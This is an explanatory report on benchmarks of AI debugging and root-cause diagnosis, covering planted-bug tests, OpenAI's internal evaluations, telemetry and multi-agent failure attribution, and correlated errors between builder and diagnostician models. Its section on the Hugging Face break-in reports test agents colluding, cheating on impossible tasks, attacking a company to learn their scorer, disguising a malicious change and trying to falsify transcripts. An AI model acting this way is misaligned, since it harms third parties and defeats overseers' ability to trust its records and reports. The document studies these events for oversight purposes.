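One of the most realistic bugs was in a repository of code for identifying dog breeds. A neural network has a training mode, in which some of its layers keep updating their statistics about the data, and an evaluation mode, in which those statistics stay fixed. The code switches the network to evaluation mode for the validation check at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), and should then switch it back. The injector moved the command that switches on training mode so that it ran only once, before the first epoch, and the network trained with frozen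 statistics for the remaining 44 of its 45 epochs. The bug didn't cause a crash, and searching for the command wouldn't have exposed it, because the command was still in the code.

Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5 for realism and 27% to 28% of the others. Repository difficulty doesn't fully explain this gap, because among ten-bug repositories that contained both kinds, the model removed 12 of 93 realistic bugs and 29 of 104 less realistic ones.

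Some of these failures are understandable because many of the realistic bugs are choices that would be reasonable in another project, such as a smoothing constant that is too high for this dataset. Only an experiment or knowledge of the author's intent could show that the value should be 0.2 and not 5.0. The injector also often added a comment giving a plausible reason for the change. Haroon and colleagues had found that misleading comments can impair a model's debugging even when the fault is simple.

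Still, the faults in a real pipeline are more likely to resemble the dog-breed bug than sabotage. A benchmark that mixes the two probably overstates how well its solvers would do on real mistakes.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Claude Haiku 5.5 judged whether each bug had a genuine fix. Wu and colleagues had a human expert check AI realism ratings in their study. The expert found 27 of 30 bugs plausible and agreed with the AI's broad category for 27 of the 30. Nobody reports a similar check of the repair verdicts.

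Small errors by the judge, Haiku 5.5, would have large effects in repositories with many bugs. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct fixes, it would fail 2% of complete repairs in repositories with one bug, about 18% in those with ten, and about 64% in those with fifty. If it wrongly accepted incorrect fixes, it would count some incomplete repairs as complete. The judge has an easier job than the solver because it can see the correct code, but the full-repair figures for the larger repositories are still too uncertain to justify their decimal places.

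It is also unclear how much the results depend on which model planted the bugs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in the larger experiment, but Wu and colleagues don't name the model used for the 22 repositories. If it was another Claude model, the best solvers were looking for bugs created by a closely related model.

Training on planted bugs helps a model find more of them. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on bugs that AI agents had planted in other repositories. Its success rate rose from 14% to 73% with one bug and from 0% to 18% with ten, one repository more than Opus 5.5. On output bugs, it rose from 4% to 83%. The model may have become a better debugger in general, since it also improved from 24% to 33% on the ordinary software issues in SWE-bench Lite. But it may also have learned a narrower habit, such as always checking the submission file. In Rasmussen's terms, that would be a useful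 new rule, but it might not help with a fault that no rule covers.

Wu and colleagues have no human baseline for debugging. They compare the repaired pipelines with the Kaggle leaderboard, which ranks people by their predictions. An experienced engineer given the same few hours and an unfamiliar repository with ten bugs might fix them all, or might do worse than Opus 5.5. The 13.6% figure is therefore evidence that models leave bugs behind, but not that a person should take over.

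The test may also underestimate the models. Wu and colleagues turned off the Claude models' extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. In practice, an engineer could also run a model several times or ask it to look again.

### Real bugs from OpenAI's research

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's most capable public model, describes an Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. The test contains 41 bugs, all from the company's own research experiments, that each took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI measures debugging ability because bugs waste computing power and delay research. It also expects debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability, since many bugs require searching through a lot of information but no new infrastructure.

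Six of the evaluation's tasks are based on problems that researchers had discovered, either misbehavior in a model or a fault in one of its training environments. The model under test has to rediscover the problem without being told what to look for. These tasks come closer than anything in BuggyMLE to testing whether an AI can notice a failure by itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a median score of 50.5% for GPT-5.5, not significantly better than the previous model's. OpenAI then reported a meaningful improvement with GPT-5.6 Sol and another with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 78.05% in September, the score that solving 32 of 41 tasks would give. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the Astra report later that month, scored slightly lower than their predecessors.

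Astra's score is still below the level that OpenAI treats as indicating "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI concludes that research debugging is "not fully solved".

The 78% score on real bugs that took people days to solve is hard to compare with the 14% full-repair rate on planted bugs, because the two tests used different models and different standards of success. BuggyMLE counts a solver as failing if it fixes only nine bugs out of ten. OpenAI is interested in whether a model can help a stuck researcher make progress. When it broke down GPT-5.5's results by estimated task length, it counted any help that would unblock the user as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause. Even by that standard, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on longer tasks.

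OpenAI's test includes only bugs that its researchers had already solved, so the human success rate is 100% by construction. This overstates how well people would do on a fresh set of problems, particularly as the researchers who solved a bug may have known the experiment well. The test also leaves out bugs that OpenAI's researchers failed to solve or never noticed. An AI diagnostician would be most valuable for those bugs, but nobody can put them in a test without first knowing the answer.

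The single score also doesn't show which kinds of task Astra solved. It could have got the same score by solving all six of the tasks about misbehaviour and bad training environments or none of them, and the difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to use the model to find silent failures.

### A harder test that OpenAI abandoned

Until recently, OpenAI also ran a test that was closer to pure diagnosis, called OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA). It consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. Some had affected the outcome of large training runs. The problems included unexpected drops in performance, strange training measurements and subtle mistakes in the code. A model had access to the code and the records of past runs, and had one attempt to identify and explain the cause, without having to fix it.

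Models did very badly. OpenAI compared three in its GPT-5.5 report, and the best, the older GPT-5.3-Codex, solved an average of 5.8% of the problems.

OpenAI dropped the test when it released GPT-5.6. A review had found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret. If the results were sound, they would suggest that models can often repair machine-learning code, or at least help repair it, but can rarely explain what went wrong.

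This weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. If half of the problems were impossible, a score of 5.8% on the whole set would be 11.6% on the solvable half, which is still very low. The score would look respectable only if nearly all the problems were impossible, and OpenAI refers to "some". But these were older models, and Astra's results on the debugging evaluation suggest that models have improved since. OPQA can't show by how much, because OpenAI no longer reports it.

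The failure of OPQA also shows one reason diagnosis is hard to test. The people who found the original cause could ask colleagues, rerun experiments and remember what they had changed the week before. Someone who later turns the case into a test has to decide which files and records to include. If they leave out the one that revealed the cause, even a perfect diagnostician will fail. The same thing can happen outside a test when an engineer asks an AI to explain a failure from incomplete records.

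### What a solve rate leaves out

Suppose an AI investigates 41 bugs and diagnoses 32 of them correctly. Its solve rate is 78% however it handles the other nine. If it admits that it doesn't know what caused them, a researcher can act on every explanation it gives. But if it gives nine wrong explanations with the same confidence as the rest, the researcher has to check all 41.

BuggyMLE contains a hint of the second problem. Opus 5.5 chose to end all 22 of its ten-bug tasks before running out of turns, but 19 of the repositories were not fully repaired. It either failed to notice that bugs remained or decided to stop anyway. This doesn't prove overconfidence, because an agent can submit a verdict that its repair is only partial, as the untrained Qwen model did at least once. Comparing the verdicts that Wu and colleagues recorded with the actual repairs would show how often each model claimed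 a success it hadn't achieved, which may be more useful to an engineer than another solve rate.

Planted bugs also differ from the unintentional mistakes an AI builder makes. Nearly every bug in the ten-bug repositories does measurable damage by itself, because the oracle tested each one alone and Wu and colleagues removed those that appeared harmless. This excludes faults that do damage only in combination. For example, an AI might write a data loader that gives times in seconds and a scheduler that expects minutes. Either module could be correct in a different program, because the fault is the mismatch between them.

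Every planted bug also has a clean version that the solver can restore. When a builder misunderstands its instructions, it may never have written a correct version. The mistake may also run consistently through every file, in which case a solver looking for a line that doesn't match the rest would miss it. OpenAI's bugs arose naturally, but the company's score doesn't distinguish faults in human-written code from faults in AI-written code.

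Outsiders can do little to check OpenAI's results. The company chose the bugs from its own private experiments, ran its own models on them and set the threshold for concern. The scores may still be right, but the unsolvable problems in OPQA stayed in use until OpenAI itself reviewed them. BuggyMLE's procedure is easier to repeat because the competitions are public. Another team could use a different company's model as the injector, have people check the judge's verdicts, and give the same broken repositories to a few experienced engineers.

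## How well do they find causes from logs and records?

An agent working on a BuggyMLE repository can run the pipeline, change a line and run it again, but rerunning a failed system isn't always practical. Repeating a training run that failed after three weeks may cost too much, and the conditions that broke a service for an hour may never recur. The agent then has to work from whatever the system recorded at the time.

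Suppose a training job on a large cluster keeps restarting. The cause is a storage server that has run out of memory and responds slowly. The programs that load the training data time out waiting for it and write thousands of error messages. A monitor detects that the job has stopped making progress and restarts it, which sets off an alarm.

The storage server stopped reporting its memory use when it ran out of memory, so the most useful measurement is missing. The loaders wrote nearly all the errors in the logs, even though they work properly. Somebody also installed a new version of the loader four minutes before the first restart, which makes it look responsible. On a live system, an engineer could put the old loader back and see whether the restarts stopped. With only records, the engineer has to look for evidence that would differ depending on whether the new loader caused the restarts,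 such as whether the server slowed down before it was installed.

De Kleer and Williams's program could choose the most informative measurement available in a circuit. An AI system diagnosing a failure from logs has to work with measurements that someone chose months earlier, without knowing what would fail.

### From an incident report to the faulty code

Engineers often have to find causes from logs and records in distributed systems, which run on many computers that coordinate over a network. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bugs from 11 such systems. An agent gets the incident report, any logs or other evidence that came with it, and the code as it was before the fix. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. It doesn't have to repair them, so it gets no credit for a patch that happens to work.

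To establish the right answers, three people independently studied each historical fix, marked the smallest block of old code that contained the bug, and then reconciled their versions. The median block is four lines long, in systems that can run to millions of lines. Almost half of the bugs involve more than one block. The evidence is often limited, with no usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed) in 75 cases and logs in only 20 reports.

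The table shows six of the 13 models that the researchers tested in the same simple scaffold. Coverage is the share of faulty blocks that the agent named, and precision is the share of named blocks that were faulty. A bug counts as unstable if coverage varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts.

| Model | Right file found | Block coverage | Block precision | Unstable bugs (of 120) |
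|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.2% | 62.0% | 49.2% | 33 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 33 |

The top three models are too close to rank because the margin of error on each coverage figure is about seven points. They usually find the right file, but more than half of the blocks they name are not part of the cause, so an engineer would still have to work out which ones matter.

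The grading is slightly too strict. The researchers reviewed 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that had scored zero and found that four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different point where someone could have prevented it. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete.

An agent's performance depends heavily on the incident report. For bugs without a stack trace, Astra's coverage was 94.8% when the report named the faulty function, which is already part of the diagnosis, and 65.6% when the report named no faulty code.

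One of the bugs was in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, and the bug report included server logs. Successful and failed runs both opened the right log early. The successful runs searched it for the word "Exception" and found the decisive error. The failed runs read particular line numbers, or searched for messages about how the servers elect a leader, and found only other, temporary errors. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, which isn't surprising when so much depends on one search term.

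Jiang and colleagues also found what they call tunnel vision, where agents rarely recover from a bad start. In 98 of the 124 runs they could analyse, the agent finally blamed one of the first two files it had opened, and 71 of those runs succeeded. Only nine of the other 26 succeeded, though those runs probably include harder bugs. Most of the 124 runs used a scaffold that the researchers tested only with two older models, so Astra may recover from a bad start more often.

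A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. In a small trial with six bugs, a repair agent edited the right block in 11% of attempts with no diagnosis, 50% with a good diagnosis, and 0% with a poor one.

Agents tested on old public bugs may find the published answer. An automatic check flagged 102 of 360 attempts by GPT-5.4 because they contained the bug's original identifier. The number fell to four after the researchers deleted later changes from the code's history. They can't rule out that the models had also seen some of the bugs in training.

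### Tracing an outage to its source

Many large websites consist of dozens of small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. When one fails, the services that depend on it often fail too. Engineers look for the original failure in telemetry, which includes logs, measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow each request from service to service.

In OpenRCA, a benchmark of real failures, half an hour of telemetry comes to about 2 GB, according to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026). That is far more than a model can read at once, so an agent has to write code to search it. The benchmark's own agent often skips files and settles on the first anomaly it detects. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of the cases. *EviRCA* (2026) suggests that this is because raw measurements carry little of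 the meaning that models have learned to find in language and code, and because there is no easy way to test a conclusion.

OpenRCA grades only the final answer. In the storage example, an agent might correctly blame the server because its figures look odd, but wrongly claim that the server broke the monitor directly. The agent would get full marks, although an engineer who believed its explanation would look for a connection that doesn't exist.

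*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades whether a model traces the path from cause to symptom, as well as whether it names the cause. It uses 500 failures caused by deliberately inserted faults, so the researchers knew where each failure began and could follow its effects forward. On average, the 11 models tested found the exact set of faulty services in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, and in 61.5% they also linked it to the symptom by a path that the researchers had verified. About one in five of the answers that named a faulty service therefore lacked a verified path to the symptom.

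Many of the same researchers then studied 5,000 diagnostic runs in *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 500 failures inserted into a train-booking system. Using the same scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a faulty service in 90.0% of cases and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 79.2%. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), the best of 11 earlier methods scored 37% on the full set of failures. Sonnet's 90% can't be compared directly with the 20.7% in *OpenRCA 2.0*, because Sonnet only had to name one faulty service, while the lower figure requires naming all of them and nothing else.

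Sonnet was also much more accurate than Qwen when the fault was far from the symptom. Qwen's accuracy fell from 85.5% when the fault and symptom were two steps apart to 57.1% when they were five steps apart, while Sonnet's fell from 88.2% to 85.7%.

But Sonnet explained how the fault had spread only about as well as Qwen did. Lu and colleagues scored each explanation by doubling the number of correct links and dividing by the number of links reported plus the number in the true path. If the true path has five links and an agent reports four, three of them correct, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67. Sonnet also averaged 0.67 in the cases where it had named a faulty service, and Qwen averaged 0.66.

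Sonnet's 50 wrong diagnoses contain the same kinds of mistakes an engineer could make in the storage example, often several at once. In 42% of them, the agent blamed the most conspicuous anomaly, as someone might blame the loaders. In 30%, it took missing or flat data as a sign of health, which is how an engineer could overlook the server that had stopped reporting. The most common error, in 86%, was misreading what a measurement meant. The agent typically confused the service that made a call with the one that received it, which reverses cause and effect.

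Wrong diagnoses also took more rounds of queries, about 38 compared with 31 for correct ones. Harder cases would take more work, so this doesn't mean that agents should stop sooner, but a long investigation isn't a reason to trust a diagnosis.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tested models on recorded snapshots of 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a cluster of computers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in May, at 47%. An answer scored zero if it missed any cause and lost marks for each incorrect cause it added. Some models lost marks for naming the tool that the testers had used to insert the fault. The tool did cause the failure in an ordinary sense, so the models' only mistake was to trace the failure further back than the testers wanted.

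These tests depend on inserted faults, which limits what they cover. Lu and colleagues used 500 failures from a set of 1,430. The set's creators selected those 1,430 from 9,152 inserted faults, keeping only faults that noticeably affected users, so results on the set provide little evidence of whether agents could find a silent bug.

### When several agents share the work

An AI-built system may consist of several AI agents that pass work to one another. Diagnosing a wrong final result then means working out from the transcript which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they have defined the right answer in different ways.

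Suppose a research agent downloads last year's data by mistake at step 2, and a programming agent analyses it correctly at step 3. At step 4, a reviewing agent checks the date, misreads it and approves the work. The system publishes the result at step 5 without another check.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure, which is the download at step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest point when failure became inevitable. That is the approval at step 4, because until then the reviewer could have caught the mistake.

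*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a third definition, under which a step is a cause if doing it correctly, and letting the rest unfold from there, would have saved the result. The paper accepts that several steps can qualify, as the download (step 2) and the review (step 4) both do here. An engineer would need to know about step 2 to prevent bad downloads and about step 4 to improve reviews. A diagnostician that names only one of them could be marked right or wrong depending on the benchmark.

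The imagined correction is also hard to check from a transcript, because you would have to restart the system at step 4 with a correct review, and language models may behave differently each time. You also can't assume that a bad step in a failed run caused the failure, because successful runs contain bad steps too. *DataTrace* cites a study of coding agents in which between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, had reached a correct repair by a chaotic or unverified process.

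Benchmarks usually report how often a diagnostician names the right agent and how often it names the right step. Naming the agent is much easier. If four agents each take ten turns, a random guess has a one in four chance of picking the right agent and a one in forty chance of picking the right step. Knowing only that the programming agent made a mistake somewhere in its ten turns may not help much.

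The fault can also lie in the ordinary code that connects the agents. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) classified 1,268 posts and pieces of code in which developers had run into bugs while building software agents. Some categories are common in all kinds of software, such as faulty logic, wrong settings and incompatible library versions. Others are specific to language models. In a parsing bug, the model's reply isn't in the format the next piece of code requires. In a prompting bug, the program sends the model wrong or incomplete instructions. In a model bug, a developer gives a model a task it can't do, such as asking a chat model to draw a picture.

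This collection is better evidence of the kinds of bug that exist than of how common they are, because a bug that nobody noticed wouldn't lead to a forum post or a fix.

Islam and colleagues also cite an earlier test of how well coding agents repair this kind of software. The best of three agents resolved 32% of ordinary software issues but only 3% of issues in agent systems. Newer agents may have narrowed the gap.

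### What the records need to contain

Some of these bugs are impossible to tell apart without the right records. If a log contains only "parsing failed", the fault could be in the prompt, the model or the parser. The exact prompt and the model's raw reply show whether the program asked for the right format and whether the model supplied it.

The table lists records that would help to prevent the mistakes described above.

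| What the diagnostician needs to know | What to record |
|---|---|
| Was this already happening before the failure? | The same measurements from a healthy period |
| Which event came first? | The time of every action, on synchronised clocks |
| Is a silent component healthy or dead? | A regular signal that it sends even when it has nothing to report |
| Which service called which? | An identifier that follows each request through the system |
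| What did the model receive and produce? | The full prompt and the unprocessed reply |
| What exactly was running? | The versions of the code, libraries, model and data |
| Could the system have changed its own records? | A copy stored where the system can't alter it |

Recording everything would take a lot of resources and make causes harder to find. But version numbers and timestamps are usually easy to record and very hard to recover afterwards.

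The last row might seem unnecessary for ordinary software, which doesn't usually try to mislead anyone. AI agents sometimes do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

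METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to find out why. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

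The investigators reconstructed the events by matching messages to transcripts, which showed who had written a message, who had read it and what they did next. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI could retrieve.

At first, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was likely to miss agents whose earlier work led to the attack. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything, and METR substantially revised its report. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had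 a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Their explanation starts with the test, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, discovered one another and began to work together. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

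This differs from The Decoder's earlier report, citing OpenAI, that the agents broke in to steal the test solutions. If that had been the only reason, storing the solutions more securely might have removed their reason to break in. It would have done much less to stop agents that were trying to work out how the test was scored.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. The investigators ran many copies of it, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and picked out passages for people to inspect. The investigators checked what they could, but the messages were hard to understand out of context and so were the AI's reports, so they often had to accept its findings without verifying them.

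They caught some serious errors. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear.

METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read that much material in six days, so the realistic alternative was a far less complete investigation.

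GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of investigator because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed if the model had.

The records were not entirely reliable. The agents had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one command that was not what it appeared to be. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it can't rule out a more successful attempt, which might have left no trace in the transcripts. METR also doesn't know why so many agents stopped early on July 12.

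The investigators also could not run an experiment to test their explanation that impossible tasks drove the agents to cheat. If it was right, the same agents should have been much less likely to attack when given only solvable tasks. But about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

METR had earlier urged AI companies to investigate how training produces the motives behind such incidents, The Decoder reported, but METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training might explain why the agents acted so readily on requests from the message board, but the investigators did not investigate that possibility.

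## Do the builder and the diagnostician miss the same faults?

METR's investigators had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol would lie to them about its own copies. Even an honest diagnostician may read faulty code and see nothing wrong if it would have made the same mistake as the builder.

You can't tell from accuracy figures how often the builder and the diagnostician will miss the same fault. Two systems that each fail on 20% of cases could fail on the same 20% or have no failures in common.

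### Working separately, failing together

Engineers first studied this problem in N-version programming, a safety technique in which several teams write the same program without talking to one another. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works best if the teams' mistakes are unrelated, because then two versions will rarely be wrong at the same time.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate work doesn't guarantee unrelated failures. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If you pick two programmers at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

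Chance that both fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and the variance, Var(θ), measures how much the failure rate differs between inputs. If the programs failed independently, the chance of a joint failure would be E[θ]² alone. Eckhardt and Lee proved that this happens only if θ is the same for practically every input. If some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if they were written separately.

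The formula also works if x is a type of fault and "failing" means creating it (for a builder) or missing it (for a diagnostician). Suppose an AI-built system has 1,000 places where a mistake is possible. At 800 of them, the builder has a 5% chance of making the mistake and the diagnostician has the same chance of missing it. At the other 200, both chances are 80%.

| | Easy places | Hard places | Total |
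|---|---|---|---|
| Places where a mistake is possible | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Faults the builder creates | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Faults the diagnostician misses | 2 | 128 | 130 |

The builder and the diagnostician each fail on an average of 20% of tasks. If they failed independently, you would expect 40 undiagnosed faults in 1,000 tasks (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). The actual number is 130, because both tend to fail on the same tasks. They have the same failure rate on any given task, but that rate varies across tasks with a variance of 0.09. The probability that both fail is the square of the average rate plus this variance (0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13).

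### The odds once something has broken

Someone who asks for a diagnosis already has a fault, so the 800 places where the builder succeeded are irrelevant. The diagnostician misses 130 of the 200 faults, or 65%. The rate is this high because 160 of the 200 are in places where the diagnostician is weak.

On a benchmark that planted faults evenly across all 1,000 places, the same diagnostician would miss 20% of them. Solve rates on planted bugs, such as those Wu and colleagues measured, could therefore be a poor guide to how well a model diagnoses faults that it or a similar model creates.

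The 65% figure is based on the assumption that a mistake is as easy to miss as it is to make. That may be too pessimistic, because the diagnostician knows that something is wrong and can run tests, while the builder had no such warning. Suppose the diagnostician misses half as many faults, 2.5% in the easy places and 40% in the hard ones. Its average miss rate is then 10%, but it still misses 65 of this builder's 200 faults, or about 33%, which is more than three times its average.

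The result is very different if the diagnostician has other weaknesses. Say it misses 80% of faults in 200 of the places that the builder finds easy, and 5% everywhere else. It would miss only about 9% of the builder's faults, although its average is still 20%. For a builder A and a diagnostician B from different pools, the formula becomes:

Chance that both fail = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if A and B tend to find the same things hard. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, as it is here. Littlewood and Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's analysis in this direction. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), Littlewood and Miller argued that developing the versions by different methods could make the combined system more dependable.

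If the same model builds the system and diagnoses it, the pool is all the runs that model might produce. In the extreme case, the model would make some mistakes on every run and never make others. Its θ would be 1 for the first kind and 0 for the rest, and it would miss every fault it created. Running it again helps only to the extent that its mistakes vary.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defence

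How much θ varies in practice has to be measured by experiment. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to work separately, each writing a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and each student's version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

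Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases. More than one student also overlooked one of the two possible arrangements of three points on a straight line.

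The students had varied backgrounds, and the shared mistakes appeared at both universities. Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and tests may be better at catching one-off slips than common misconceptions, so the faults that survive are disproportionately the shared ones. An AI diagnostician usually sees a failure only after the builder has run its own checks. If they are right, those checks will already have removed many of the faults that a second reviewer would easily have caught.

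### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in 2026. They gave the original specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on a million inputs.

The other 21 tended to fail together. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, two or more failed on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected.

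Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, the first circle can be enormous, while the second only has to span the two outer points. The program then reports that the points don't fit when they do.

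Using a different company's agent or another programming language offered limited protection against shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs that had failed at least once. When both came from the same agent tool, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. When they came from different tools, 87 of 158 (55%) did. But none of the 11 accepted programs written with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed. Missing the circle problem was therefore common but not universal, and someone who happened to choose one of those models for a second opinion would have had a much better chance of spotting it.

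Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three of the agents' programs and counted how often the majority was wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. However, the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program had made, including those of a program that failed over 10,000 times, but it did almost nothing to remove the shared mistake.

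The experiment used one small program, and each combination of model, tool and language had only one attempt. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models may have seen it in training. More importantly, the experiment compares builders only with other builders. An agent that would have confused the two circles might still find the error if someone showed it three points that the program had misjudged. It could plot the points, calculate the distances and see that they fit. It would probably do worse if it knew only that the system sometimes failed to launch.

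### When wrong answers agree

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can easily compare hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined more than 350. When two models both got a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. On a harder leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

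Kim and colleagues' measure differs from joint failure. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and checked whether the wrong answers matched. Joint failure determines how many faults stay undiagnosed, but whether you would notice depends on whether the wrong diagnoses agree. If two AI systems blame different components, you know that at least one is wrong, but if both wrongly blame the scheduler, you may stop looking even though the fault is elsewhere.

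Joint failure is also common on these tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 questions, and every model got the same 160 wrong. If the models failed independently, this would essentially never happen, even if each got half the questions wrong. The official answers to some of those questions may have been wrong, in which case the models were right to agree.

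Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company. Systems can still become more reliable as this happens. In the earlier example, suppose that a new model no longer makes or misses any of the easy mistakes but is no better at the hard ones. The number of faults falls from 200 to 160, but the number the diagnostician misses falls only from 130 to 128, so the share it misses rises from 65% to 80%.

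### Judges that like their own mistakes

Shared errors also affect how an AI judges another AI's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with a way to measure similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. A standard measure, called error consistency, asks how far the actual figure has moved from chance towards complete agreement:

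k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Independent models would be expected to score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together score 1. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and to use the probability a model assigns to each option as well as its final choice.

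The researchers then had nine models mark, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The favouritism remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, but it was weaker for the larger judges.

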